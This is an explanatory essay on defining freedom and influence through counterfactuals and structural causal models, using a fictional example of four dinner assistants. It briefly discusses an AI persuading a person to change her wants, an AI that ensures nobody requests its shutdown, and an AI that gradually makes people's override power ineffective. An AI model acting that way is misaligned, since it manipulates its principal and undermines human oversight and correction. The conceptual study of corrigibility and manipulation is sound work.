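# Defining Human Freedom and Influence Through Counterfactuals, as Goals for AI

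## The claim that freedom is a counterfactual concept

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different while the rest of the situation stayed the same. An example is "if Ana had asked for chili, she would have got chili." Philosophers have used such statements to analyse causation, knowledge, harm, freedom and much else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). People who work on AI safety care about freedom because they want AI systems to leave people free, and for that a machine needs a more exact account of freedom than people usually give each other.

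In the LessWrong post *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled wrote that "freedom seems to me to be a counterfactual concept". The post is mainly about decision theory and mentions freedom only in a list of things that counterfactuals are useful for. tailcalled reasons that a big part of being free is being able to influence things, that influence is a causal notion, and that causal notions need counterfactuals to define them. tailcalled adds that an AI has to assess these counterfactuals from outside the person whose freedom is at stake, so they are a different kind from the ones people use to make their own decisions.

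tailcalled filed the remark under corrigibility. Corrigibility, a research problem since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), is an AI's disposition to let its principal, the person it works for and answers to, correct, redirect or stop it, without manipulating that person. Designers want it because a half-learned goal can give an AI reason to resist further changes, as Hudson (2025) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation*, and they want an exact definition because without one they can't check whether a design has the property.

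The post gives the least support to its claim that freedom is largely influence. By calling influence "a big part" of freedom, tailcalled leaves room for other parts but doesn't name them. The claim that influence is causal is largely accepted. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues treat influence and response as causal concepts in their introduction to a series of posts on causality and AI safety. They treat manipulation as causal too, because it concerns what led someone to act or believe as they do.

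In a standard illustration of the claim that causal notions need counterfactuals, Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, and the window then shatters. Suzy's throw is a cause because the window would have stayed whole without it, whereas it would have shattered even if Billy had not tied his shoes. David Lewis developed this idea into an analysis of causation in 1973. Most philosophers now think the simple version needs revision, though even its critics accept that they must give some account of how causation and counterfactuals are connected. tailcalled gives a more everyday example. Poison is hard to define by its chemical structure but easy to define by what it would do to a person's health if the person swallowed it. On this view, freedom must also be defined by what would happen, and trying to define it by listing the physical features of a free person's surroundings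 would be hopeless.

The same post maintains that causality is real and that people made up counterfactuals. If counterfactuals derive from causal facts, using them to define influence, a causal notion, seems circular. The way out is to start from mechanisms, the laws by which one thing produces another. A counterfactual is a question about what those mechanisms would produce if someone altered one of them, and influence is a pattern in the answers. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can spell out the mechanisms without using counterfactuals again, so the circularity may only have moved to the description of the mechanisms. The dispute doesn't affect the calculations of a designer who already has a model of the system.

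### How to compute a counterfactual

The usual tool for those calculations is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the equation systems that economists wrote in the 1940s and 1950s. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines a model as two sets of variables and a set of functions. The model does not explain the values of the background variables, U. Every other variable has its own equation, v = f(other variables, background), which represents a physical process that produces the effect from its causes. The equations run in only one direction, so an equation in which rain switches off a sprinkler does not imply that the sprinkler can stop the rain. The values of the background variables determine all the others, so a probability distribution over the background variables gives a probability for every outcome.

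Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden as an example in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. There is a 30% chance of rain. The sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining. The grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and not otherwise. We can ask three questions about a sprinkler that is off.

Someone who looks out of the window and sees that the sprinkler is off can infer that it is raining, so the grass will certainly be green. Someone who switches the sprinkler off by hand, without looking at the sky, learns nothing about the weather, and the probability that the grass will be green is 30%. A third person saw the sprinkler running and the grass green, and wonders whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. The sprinkler runs only when there is no rain, so nothing would have turned the grass green without it, and the probability is zero.

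So the same phrase, "the sprinkler is off", can lead to 100%, 30% or 0%. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining, and arranges them as layers of a hierarchy.

The 30% comes from an intervention, written do(X = x), which deletes the equation for X and sets X to the constant x. The other equations stay, so only variables downstream of X can change as a result. If the old equation for X also stayed, the model would contradict itself, because it would contain both "the sprinkler runs when it is dry" and "it is dry and the sprinkler is off". Pearl remarks that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to his definition in 1966 but got stuck because they had no operation for deleting the equation.

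With interventions in hand, the definition of a counterfactual takes one line. Pearl writes Yₓ(u) = y for "Y would be y had X been x, in background situation u", and defines Yₓ(u) as the solution for Y in the model in which the constant x has replaced X's equation. Usually nobody knows u exactly, so the calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use what actually happened to infer the background facts. (The sprinkler was on, so it wasn't raining.)
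2. **Action.** Intervene: replace the equation for X by X = x. (Sprinkler off.)
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the inferred background and read off Y. (No rain, no sprinkler, no green grass.)

In Lewis's rival account of counterfactuals, one looks for the possible world most similar to ours in which the "if" part holds. This account has trouble with a sentence that Kit Fine discussed in 1975: "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." The sentence seems true, yet a world in which someone had quietly disconnected the switch looks far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. Pearl's method avoids this problem because do(button = pressed) changes the button and leaves the wiring alone, though someone must first specify the wiring in a causal model.

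### Ana and her four assistants

The following fictional example illustrates the definitions. An AI assistant provides the dinner Ana eats at home. Four variables describe an evening.

- U is her inclination: what she was disposed to want before anyone worked on her. It is the only background variable.
- W is her want, what she desires when the time comes to order. Normally W = U.
- S is her request, what she says. Normally S = W.
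- M is the meal she gets, either pizza or chili.

The equation for M depends on which assistant she has. The obedient assistant serves what she asks for, so M = S. The mind-reader detects what she wants and ignores what she says, so M = W. The fixed assistant makes pizza every night, so M = pizza. The persuader also serves what she asks for, so M = S, but it first talks her into wanting pizza. This changes a second equation, from W = U to W = pizza.

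Suppose Ana is inclined to pizza. The obedient assistant serves pizza because she asks for it, and the mind-reader serves it because it detects that she wants it. The fixed assistant was going to make pizza anyway. The persuader doesn't need to change what she wants, because she already wants pizza. In all four households, Ana is inclined to pizza, wants it, asks for it and gets it. No one could tell from a year of such evenings which assistant she has.

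If Ana sometimes leaned towards chili during the year, an observer could identify some of the assistants. The fixed assistant would bring pizza even when she ordered chili. The persuader could also be identified if someone had recorded her inclination before the conversation. But the obedient assistant and the mind-reader would still produce identical records as long as Ana asked for what she wanted. To tell them apart, an observer would need an evening when she asked for one thing but wanted another, and ordinarily there are none.

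This is an instance of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues. For almost all structural causal models, data from one layer of the hierarchy leave questions at the higher layers open, so observation alone does not settle what an intervention would do. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound on the resulting error. Any method that learns from observation alone has a worst-case error of at least half the rate at which two models that fit all the observations can disagree about the results of interventions. Once the only situations missing from the data are ones that never arise, more data of the same kind does not lower the bound. Suppose someone has to predict what Ana gets when an outsider changes her request to chili, and can't rule out either the obedient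 assistant or the mind-reader. Those two models always disagree about the result, so the bound is one half, the same error rate as tossing a coin.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also show the effect in real networks. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits each, in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same sort. When the researchers then edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shape in 26% of cases, as often as labels based on ink colour did. The test on unedited pictures had not revealed what the networks were responding to.

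We can use interventions to see how Ana's assistants differ. We start from the evening when she is inclined towards pizza and set one variable at a time to chili.

| Assistant | What actually happens | M under do(S = chili) | M under do(W = chili) | M under do(U = chili) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | pizza | chili | chili | chili |
| Mind-reader | pizza | pizza | chili | chili |
| Fixed | pizza | pizza | pizza | pizza |
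| Persuader | pizza | chili | chili | pizza |

The intervention do(S = chili) changes Ana's request but not her preference. She still wants pizza, but the assistant receives a request for chili, perhaps because she misspoke or somebody altered the order slip. The obedient assistant and the persuader both act on requests, so both bring chili. The mind-reader brings pizza, because no causal path leads from what Ana says to what it cooks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) uses the same rule for an agent's decisions: if no directed path runs from a decision to a variable, changing the decision does not change the variable, so the decision has no influence on it.

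Under do(W = chili), she wants chili, so she asks for it as usual. Only the fixed assistant still serves pizza. The persuader serves chili, even though it aims to stop her wanting it, because an intervention on W cuts W off from all its usual causes. In the persuader's household, those causes include the persuader's talk.

Under do(U = chili), the persuader can still change what Ana wants. She starts the evening leaning towards chili, but the persuader makes her want pizza, so she asks for pizza and gets it. The obedient assistant and the mind-reader both serve chili, and the fixed assistant serves pizza as always.

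No two rows of the table are alike, so the three tests separate all four assistants. Two tests would be enough to identify them, but a single test with two possible results would not. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that repeatedly picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, runs it, and eliminates every candidate whose prediction was wrong. One could change the request first. If chili arrives, the assistant is the obedient one or the persuader; if pizza arrives, it is the mind-reader or the fixed one. Changing the inclination then identifies the assistant in either case. The want test isn't needed for this, but it shows whether dinner depends on what Ana wants at the moment of ordering.

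Technical definitions already use tests of this form. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define an obedient AI as one for which P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 means that a human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the system has shut down. They distinguish this from a weaker condition, which requires only that the AI never disobey a shutdown request that is actually made. An AI that made sure nobody asked it to shut down would automatically meet the weaker condition. The condition with do() concerns what the AI would do if the request were made, however unlikely that is.

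### What the notation settles by decree

Ordinary English allows readings of a counterfactual that the table does not. Many listeners, if told that Ana might have asked for chili, would suppose that she must then have wanted chili, and would expect the mind-reader to serve it. Philosophers call this a backtracking reading, because it revises the past to make sense of the supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thrill-seeking friend who sits on the edge of a high roof and then steps away safely. We could say that if the friend had jumped, they would have died, or that if the friend had jumped, they would have made sure beforehand that there was a net. Both remarks seem reasonable, but structural models allow only the first kind, which Hammond and colleagues list among the models' limitations. Writing do(S = chili) therefore assumes that Ana's want stays the same, and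 the mind-reader fails that test partly because of this assumption.

The choice of variables also matters. In the discussion under Hammond and colleagues' post, a reader objected that the variables are a frame of reference, which an alien mind such as an AI's might not share. A respondent argued that once there is an agreed way to observe and set each variable, anyone who runs the experiment will get the same distribution of results. The reader then gave the example of a sensor that turns on a sprinkler whenever it detects a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts down a cube covered in a fine mix of red and blue paint, which looks violet to a human but not to the sensor, so the sprinkler stays off and a week later the grass is dead. In a second reply, a respondent granted the point but attributed the failure to the measurements, because the owner and the sensor were measuring two different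 variables under one name.

Ana's request is easy to observe and set. A stranger could swap her order slip, and everybody would agree on what had changed. Both are harder with what she wants. Hunger, an advertisement or a friend's recommendation might each make her want chili, but each would also change other things about her. Nobody has a procedure for changing only what she wants, so the right-hand column of the table has to come from a model of Ana, and its accuracy depends on that model.

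## Freedom: what would happen if the person chose differently

On the simplest definition, a person is free when she gets what she wants. By this definition, all four of Ana's assistants leave her free on an evening when she wants pizza, because all four serve it. That includes the fixed assistant, even though it would have served pizza whatever she wanted.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) attributed a closely related definition to John Stuart Mill: freedom is the ability to do what one wishes. Berlin objected that someone who can do little of what he wishes could then become free by wishing for less. Stoics and ascetics have recommended this, and Berlin compared it to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. A tyrant or "hidden persuader" could also condition people to want only the life he had planned for them. By this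 definition he would have liberated them, but Berlin thought he would have done the opposite. Ana could likewise become free under the fixed assistant by training herself never to want chili, or by having a persuader condition her not to want it.

Berlin's "negative" liberty is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes it as a matter of how many doors are open. Whether a door is open doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to go through it, so nobody gains liberty by losing interest in the shut ones. To find out whether the chili door is open, we ask what would happen if Ana tried it, which is the value of M under do(S = chili). The obedient assistant and the persuader pass this test, while the fixed assistant and the mind-reader fail it.

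The persuader passes this test, which is awkward. Berlin's tyrant presumably keeps the doors shut and teaches his subjects not to push them, but Ana's persuader shuts no doors, since she would still get chili if she asked for it. Counting open doors therefore can't explain what is wrong with the persuader. Berlin had a separate objection, taken from Kant, that manipulating people, even for their own good, treats them as objects without wills of their own. That objection concerns how Ana came to want pizza, and do(S = chili) doesn't change what she wants.

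Berlin also counted only obstacles that other human beings create. Someone who can't jump ten feet into the air doesn't lack liberty for that reason. Someone too poor to buy bread lacks it only if human arrangements have made him poor, so whether poverty limits liberty depends on one's theory of its causes. The calculation for Ana gives M = pizza both when the assistant refuses to cook chili and when the shops have run out of chilies. To separate the two cases, we also need to intervene on the assistant and check whether chili would have arrived if it had been willing to cook it. The assistant's refusal can count as an obstacle even though an AI is not a human being, because people build and install assistants, and Berlin included obstacles that people cause indirectly or unintentionally.

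### Could have, if she had chosen

In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "I could have" is often short for "I would have, if I had chosen", which philosophers call the conditional analysis. He wrote that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he did neither. In Ana's case, this analysis leads to the same calculation as the open doors, M under do(S = chili), except that any obstacle counts, human or not.

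The analysis was attractive because it seemed to reconcile freedom with determinism, the principle that everything has a cause that makes it happen. If determinism is true, Ana's past settled that she would ask for pizza, but it can still be true that she would have got chili if she had asked for it. Moore warned against confusing determinism with fatalism, the belief that the result will be the same whatever one chooses. A criminal may have been bound to commit his crime, and a sick man to catch his disease, but the criminal would have avoided the crime if he had chosen to, while the sick man would have caught the disease anyway. The same distinction holds in structural causal models, where the background settles Ana's request but do(S = chili) still has a definite outcome.

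Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer gave the standard objection in the 1960s. Chisholm argued that perhaps a murderer would have held back if he had chosen to, but was unable to choose to. In that case he could not have held back, even though the conditional is true. Lehrer's example is a man who is offered a bowl of small red sweets and has a pathological aversion to them because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so it seems that he can't take one.

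The problem is that the intervention do(choice = take) sets the man's choice directly, even though he lacks the ability to make that choice. Similarly, do(S = chili) ignores everything the persuader did to Ana before she ordered.

Moore anticipated this objection and gave two answers. The first applies his analysis again, to the choice itself. Ana could have chosen chili if she would have chosen it after making an effort to. People do sometimes talk themselves into things, so this is a real ability, but a critic can then ask whether she could have made the effort. Moore's second answer was that hardly anyone can know for certain beforehand what a person will choose, and in that sense her other options remain possible. This is a poor basis for freedom from a capable AI, because if an assistant learned to predict Ana's orders without error, her other options would stop being possible in Moore's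 sense, even though nothing about her or her kitchen had changed. Moore ended his discussion unsure that either answer was enough.

Some later philosophers, including Kadri Vihvelin, have defended a more elaborate version. They treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, and say that the ability to choose includes a disposition to choose differently when there is reason to. We can then ask whether Lehrer's man would take a red sweet to save his child's life. If he would, he strongly dislikes red sweets but can overcome the dislike. If he still couldn't, he lacks the ability, and the simple conditional analysis was wrong about him.

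For Ana, this suggests testing two links. Her request should respond to her inclination, so S should change under do(U = chili). Her meal should respond to her request, so M should change under do(S = chili). The persuader breaks the first link, the mind-reader and the fixed assistant break the second, and only the obedient assistant leaves both intact.

### An intervener who never steps in

Much of the argument about "could have done otherwise" has been about blame. People excuse themselves by saying they had no choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces such excuses to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she was able to act differently. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argued that this principle is false.

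Frankfurt's first example is a threat. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his earlier decision, he acts because of the threat and isn't responsible for what he does. If he acts on his earlier decision, he is responsible, even though he would otherwise have given in to the threat. A defender of the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise can answer that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty.

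To block that answer, Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers to keep this hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees a sign that Jones will decide against what he wants, such as a twitch that always comes before such decisions, he will do whatever it takes to change the decision, using a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's nerves. Jones then decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in why Jones acted. Frankfurt proposed a replacement principle: a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. He added that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

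None of this makes Jones free to do otherwise. Frankfurt accepted that what Jones does is "not up to him". *Responsibility and Control* (1982) concludes from the example that a person can be responsible for an outcome she had no control over. But the paper denies that Frankfurt's example shows that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

Suppose Ana gets a fifth assistant, which serves whatever she asks for, except that it brings pizza if she asks for chili. Tonight she asks for pizza. If she had promised her doctor to give up pizza, she couldn't blame the assistant for the broken promise, because she ordered the pizza herself and the assistant didn't override her. She is responsible for having pizza even though she was not free to have chili, so freedom and responsibility are different things.

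If pizza and chili are the only dishes, the override assistant serves the same meal as the fixed assistant for every request. They differ in how the pizza comes about, and to represent this the model needs another variable, O, for whether the override is on. With do(S = chili, O = off), Ana gets chili, so her request determines the meal when the override is off. This is a reasonable test of responsibility. The test of freedom is do(S = chili) with the override left on, and in that case she gets pizza. Frankfurt's reasoning was similar to the first test when he pointed out that removing whatever closed off Jones's alternatives would not change what happened or why.

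Black steps in earlier than this assistant does. An assistant more like him would watch for signs that Ana was leaning towards chili and only then start to persuade her. Under do(S = chili) she would get chili, because the intervention comes after the stage at which the assistant would have acted. The simple conditional analysis therefore misses the problem. Only do(U = chili) would trigger the assistant.

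Defenders of the old principle have a reply that philosophers call the flicker of freedom. Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains the reply that Jones could have avoided giving that sign, so he still has a slight alternative. Even if this reply saves the principle, that kind of alternative gives Ana little freedom, because she eats pizza whether or not she leans towards chili.

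*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* is less sympathetic to Frankfurt. Its author, like many of Frankfurt's admirers, believes that freedom and determinism are compatible, but thinks that anyone who starts from the common-sense principle should not give it up because of these stories. Those who treat abilities as dispositions can explain why. A glass is still fragile when someone is standing by to catch it, and in the same way Jones can still decide otherwise when Black is standing by. That may well be right about Jones, but this sort of ability belongs to the person, and Ana's freedom over her dinner also depends on her kitchen. She could be able to choose chili in a house where nothing she chose would get her any.

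### Power that nobody uses

Unlike the override assistant, which has a settled plan to refuse chili, the obedient assistant gives Ana whatever she asks for, but perhaps it could refuse her if its goals changed. Philip Pettit, who defends the republican tradition in political thought, holds that this power to refuse would already make Ana less free. The tradition goes back to Rome, and its central example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he can act only with his master's permission.

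In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. A person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses that power. For example, an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking out, but lets her do so at election time, has latitude of speech but lacks liberty. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

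In a 2011 article on Berlin, Pettit supported this view, which he had held for years, by extending Berlin's argument that people can't make themselves free by shrinking their wishes. If Ana can't make herself free by adapting to the assistant, it is hard to see how she could do it by flattering the assistant until it adapted to her. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes Pettit as saying that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

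Let V represent the assistant's will, which is either willing or unwilling. When V = willing, M = S, and when V = unwilling, M = pizza. At present the assistant is willing, so do(S = chili) results in chili, but do(S = chili, V = unwilling) results in pizza. Non-domination requires that Ana get chili under both settings of V. The assistant's good nature can't guarantee this, because it is only the present setting of V, but an outside check can. Simpson gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, on the understanding that the friend will return it only with a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return it tonight, he interferes with the drinker but does not dominate him, because he does so on the drinker's terms.

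On this view, a very capable AI that could interfere with people whenever it wished would leave them unfree even if it never did so. Training it to have good values would help only if those values made it unable to interfere. According to Simpson, Pettit allows that an internal check can count if it disables the agent, as a phobia does, but a moral conviction that the agent might drop does not. So a designer would have to ask whether training has made the AI unable to want to refuse Ana or only disinclined to. Pettit also requires that a dominating agent know of its power, although its victim need not. An assistant that could refuse Ana would therefore begin to dominate her only when it discovered that it could.

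Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI with a settled and benevolent goal could also look after people's welfare while, over time, making their power to override it ineffective.

### Whether anyone can escape domination

Republican freedom may demand too much. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him by himself, though any two could do it together. In one version all three masters are kind, and in the other one of them is ready to attack. Simpson argues that the slave is unfree in both versions, because in both it would be sensible for him to stay on good terms with his masters.

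Simpson illustrates the second version with a Dalit, a member of the caste once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. He is strong and armed, so only a group could overpower him. The villagers have all come to reject the caste system, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. Only this change in their convictions protects him, and Pettit refuses to count that kind of internal check. But everybody lives among people who could gang up on them, so if that possibility is enough for domination, nobody has ever been free.

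Niko Kolodny suggested, but did not endorse, a test that would avoid this result. We suppose that one agent wills to interfere, hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including all other agents' wills, and check whether interference follows. This is an intervention on a single variable. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the three masters' wills. When only the first master is hostile, do(V₂ = hostile) leads to an attack, so the second master dominates the slave, and likewise the third. When all three are kind, changing any one master's will does not lead to an attack, so the slave is free under this test.

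Simpson replied that the test has to allow for setting several people's wills at once, because groups have powers that none of their members has. Holidaymakers on a beach can form a human chain and rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. Pettit's theory also depends on such powers. In it, the state protects individuals from one another, and the people keep the state in check by being ready to resist it, in the last resort by revolution, which no citizen can start alone. If a joint power counts before anyone has organised it, Ana's neighbours have one over her, but if it doesn't count until then, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates them all.

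Kolodny later made a similar objection in a book, and Pettit replied by distinguishing two senses of "possible". In the first, it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, which is a fact about that agent as it is now. In the second, it is possible *that* an agent with such a power will come into existence, which should worry you only to the extent that it is probable. Scattered people who might one day combine against you are a possibility of the second kind. A group dominates you when its members know that the others would back them. In a café full of hostile racists, for example, any customer could order you out and count on the others' support.

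This partly answers Simpson's dilemma. Citizens may know that they would support each other against a tyrannical government and have no such understanding about Ana. But freedom then depends on what people know about one another, which can change quickly without anybody becoming stronger. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends a different restriction, proposed by Dorothea Gädeke, under which the ability to interfere is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural asymmetry of power. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses Icardi's further suggestion that this account can identify an objectionable asymmetry that Kolodny's own account misses.

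Kolodny would replace domination with subordination, the condition of ranking as another person's inferior. As Pettit describes the view, only individual human beings can stand in that relation, and they must register it in some way. On this view, an AI could not subordinate Ana, so the complaint would have to be about the people who control the AI and their standing over her.

### Weighing the chance of interference

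Other critics keep the older idea of freedom as non-interference and add probabilities. *Being Free, Feeling Free* summarises their case: rogue police officers, muggers and dictators with nuclear weapons could interfere with any of us, so if the mere possibility of interference made us unfree, freedom would be impossible. They find it more plausible that unfreedom varies with how probable the interference is. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer are the main defenders of this view. They count only prevention as a loss of freedom, but they consider combinations of actions as well as single ones. Suppose Ana can order politely or rudely, and can order pizza or chili. If the assistant would refuse chili to a rude customer, Ana loses one of her four combinations, ordering chili rudely. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain much of what is bad about having to flatter a master without appealing to power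 that would never be used.

Kramer's best-known example applies well to a capable AI. A giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, could easily become their tyrant, but he detests the idea and lives happily alone in the hills. Kramer holds that the giant's existence barely reduces his neighbours' freedom. Pettit's view implies that the giant dominates them if he really can subdue them whenever he likes.

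Suppose each of the three masters has a 1% chance of turning hostile, independently of the others. If one is already hostile, only one more must turn, and the slave's risk of attack is about 2%. If all three are kind, two must turn, and the risk is about 0.03%. On the probability view, Simpson's two versions are therefore quite different, whereas Simpson finds the slave unfree in both.

That last figure is low mainly because it assumes the masters turn hostile independently. If they were three copies of one AI system, and whatever turned one of them hostile turned them all, the risk would be the full 1%, more than thirty times as high. Pettit's condition for group domination would also be easier to satisfy, because copies have more reason than strangers to expect one another's support. Both views therefore offer a weaker defence of freedom against a single AI system that serves a whole city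 than against scattered human neighbours.

The two views also require different evidence that a powerful AI leaves people free. Carter and Kramer's view requires showing that the AI is very unlikely to interfere, including in situations that have not come up yet. On Pettit's view, even showing that the probability of interference is zero would not be enough if the AI could still interfere at will. His remedy is to give someone else the power to stop it.

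### Who works the levers

The mind-reader is the hardest of Ana's assistants to judge, because it always serves what she wants but never listens to her. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between making a decision oneself and having others decide as one would have chosen. He argued that the second is also a kind of freedom, which he called effective freedom. Few people who live free of malaria drained the swamps themselves, but they are free to live the lives they would choose. Similarly, when a doctor gives an unconscious accident victim the treatment she would have picked, the doctor respects her liberty, though the patient controls nothing.

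The mind-reader takes away Ana's freedom by the standard of control, because do(S = chili) changes nothing. It seems to leave her free by the standard of effective freedom, because do(W = chili) brings her chili. But W is what she desires when she orders, and people don't always choose what they desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in the grip of a passion he would rather be rid of. Nobody obstructs him, yet he doesn't seem to be in control of his life. If Ana craves pizza but has resolved to eat chili, she acts on that resolution by asking for chili. The mind-reader brings her pizza anyway, so she has neither control nor effective freedom.

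A better mind-reader might predict what she would have asked for and serve that. As long as its predictions were right, she would have full effective freedom. But she still couldn't correct a wrong prediction, because speaking up would do nothing. And on evenings when she only decides while ordering, there might be no choice to predict beforehand. Sen valued both control and effective freedom, and did not reduce either to the other. The malaria case suggests that control matters less where everyone's choice is obvious in advance, which isn't true of dinner.

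The table starts from an evening when Ana is inclined to pizza and the assistant is willing to behave as usual.

| Definition | Intervention it relies on | Assistants that leave Ana free |
|---|---|---|
| Getting what one wants | None; compare M with W | All four |
| Berlin's open doors, Moore's conditional analysis, Sen's control | do(S = chili) | Obedient, persuader |
| Being able to choose, and getting what one chooses | do(U = chili), watching S; then do(S = chili), watching M | Obedient |
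| Sen's effective freedom, if she chooses what she wants | do(W = chili) | Obedient, mind-reader, persuader |
| Carter and Kramer's low probability of prevention | do(S = chili), averaged over how likely the assistant is to be unwilling | Obedient and persuader, as far as they are reliable |
| Pettit's non-domination | do(S = chili, V = unwilling) | None that can refuse at will, unless an outside check stops it |
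| Frankfurt's responsibility, which is not a kind of freedom | do(S = chili, O = off) | Does not apply; Ana is responsible for her order even with the override assistant |

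## Influence: how far outcomes depend on a person

The tests of freedom asked whether Ana would get chili if she asked for it. Real assistants mishear, run out of ingredients and sometimes overrule people, so the answer is usually a probability. Her request influences her meal to the extent that two interventions on it lead to different results:

P(M = chili | do(S = chili)) − P(M = chili | do(S = pizza))

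The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 for the obedient assistant and 0 − 0 = 0 for the fixed one. It is 0.8 for an assistant that follows orders on 80% of evenings and makes pizza on the rest. Without the subtraction, an assistant that made chili every night would score the same as the obedient one, because it would also bring chili whenever she asked for it. With more than two dishes, one can compare the distributions of meals or measure the difference in bits of information, as empowerment does.

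Medical researchers call the result of the same subtraction a treatment effect. Doctors can use it to judge what to expect from a prescription, but not to explain why a particular patient died. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so their treatment effects are equal. But nobody who dies after taking the first drug would have lived without it, whereas half of those who die after taking the second would have.

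Influence can be zero even when every outcome depends on what the person did. Suppose an assistant secretly tosses a coin each evening, and serves Ana the dish she asks for on heads and the other dish on tails. Whatever she asks for, she has a 50% chance of chili, so her influence is zero. Yet each evening, she would have got a different meal if she had asked for the other dish. Zero seems the right score if we care about freedom, because she can't use her request to get the dish she wants without knowing how the coin landed. If she could see the coin before ordering, she would have full influence.

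### When two people press the button

Whether someone caused an outcome on a particular occasion is a question of actual causation. Under the simple "but for" test, which identified Suzy's throw as the cause of the broken window, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose Ana's kitchen has two buttons, either of which is enough to order chili for the household, and Ana presses one while her brother Ben presses the other. The chili would still have come without Ana's press, or without Ben's. By this test neither of them caused it, which can't be right. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

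Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a harder case, in which three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, but none could have done it alone, so no single push was either necessary or sufficient. Abizadeh applies a test from legal scholarship, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The first two assassins' pushes were sufficient together, and the first assassin's push was necessary to that pair, so he is at least a partial cause. Abizadeh concludes that the political scientist Robert Dahl was wrong to say that one person exercises power over another only by getting him to do what he would not otherwise have done, because this leaves out the power people exercise together.

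The legal test fails in cases of pre-emption. One assassin injects the victim with a slow poison, and another shoots him dead before it takes effect. Under the "but for" test, the shot is not a cause, because the victim would have died anyway. Under the legal test, the shot is a cause, but so is the poison, because the dose was sufficient for death. Abizadeh accepts that only the shot caused the death, and that the test needs a further condition to exclude the poison.

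Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defined actual causation in structural causal models in a way that handles both problems. Gerstenberg (2024) explains in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that models of this kind check whether the outcome depended on the candidate cause in the actual situation and also in other situations that could have happened. If we set Ben's button to "not pressed", the chili depends on Ana's press. The same reasoning works for Ben, so both are causes. In the poisoning, we add a variable for whether the poison took effect and hold it at its actual value, "no". The death then depends on the shot. Halpern and Pearl have to restrict which changes are allowed, because otherwise we could remove the shot and count the poison as a cause. Roughly, a change must not disturb the process that actually produced the outcome. Their definition requires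 a model that represents the stages of each process, so two people who model those stages differently may disagree about the cause.

People's causal judgements follow the "but for" test quite closely but not completely. Gerstenberg describes an experiment in which one group watched animated balls collide and judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate. Another group judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 animations, the two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.96. But when A knocked into B and B knocked a third ball through the gate, participants gave B a fair amount of responsibility, even though they thought the third ball would have gone through without B.

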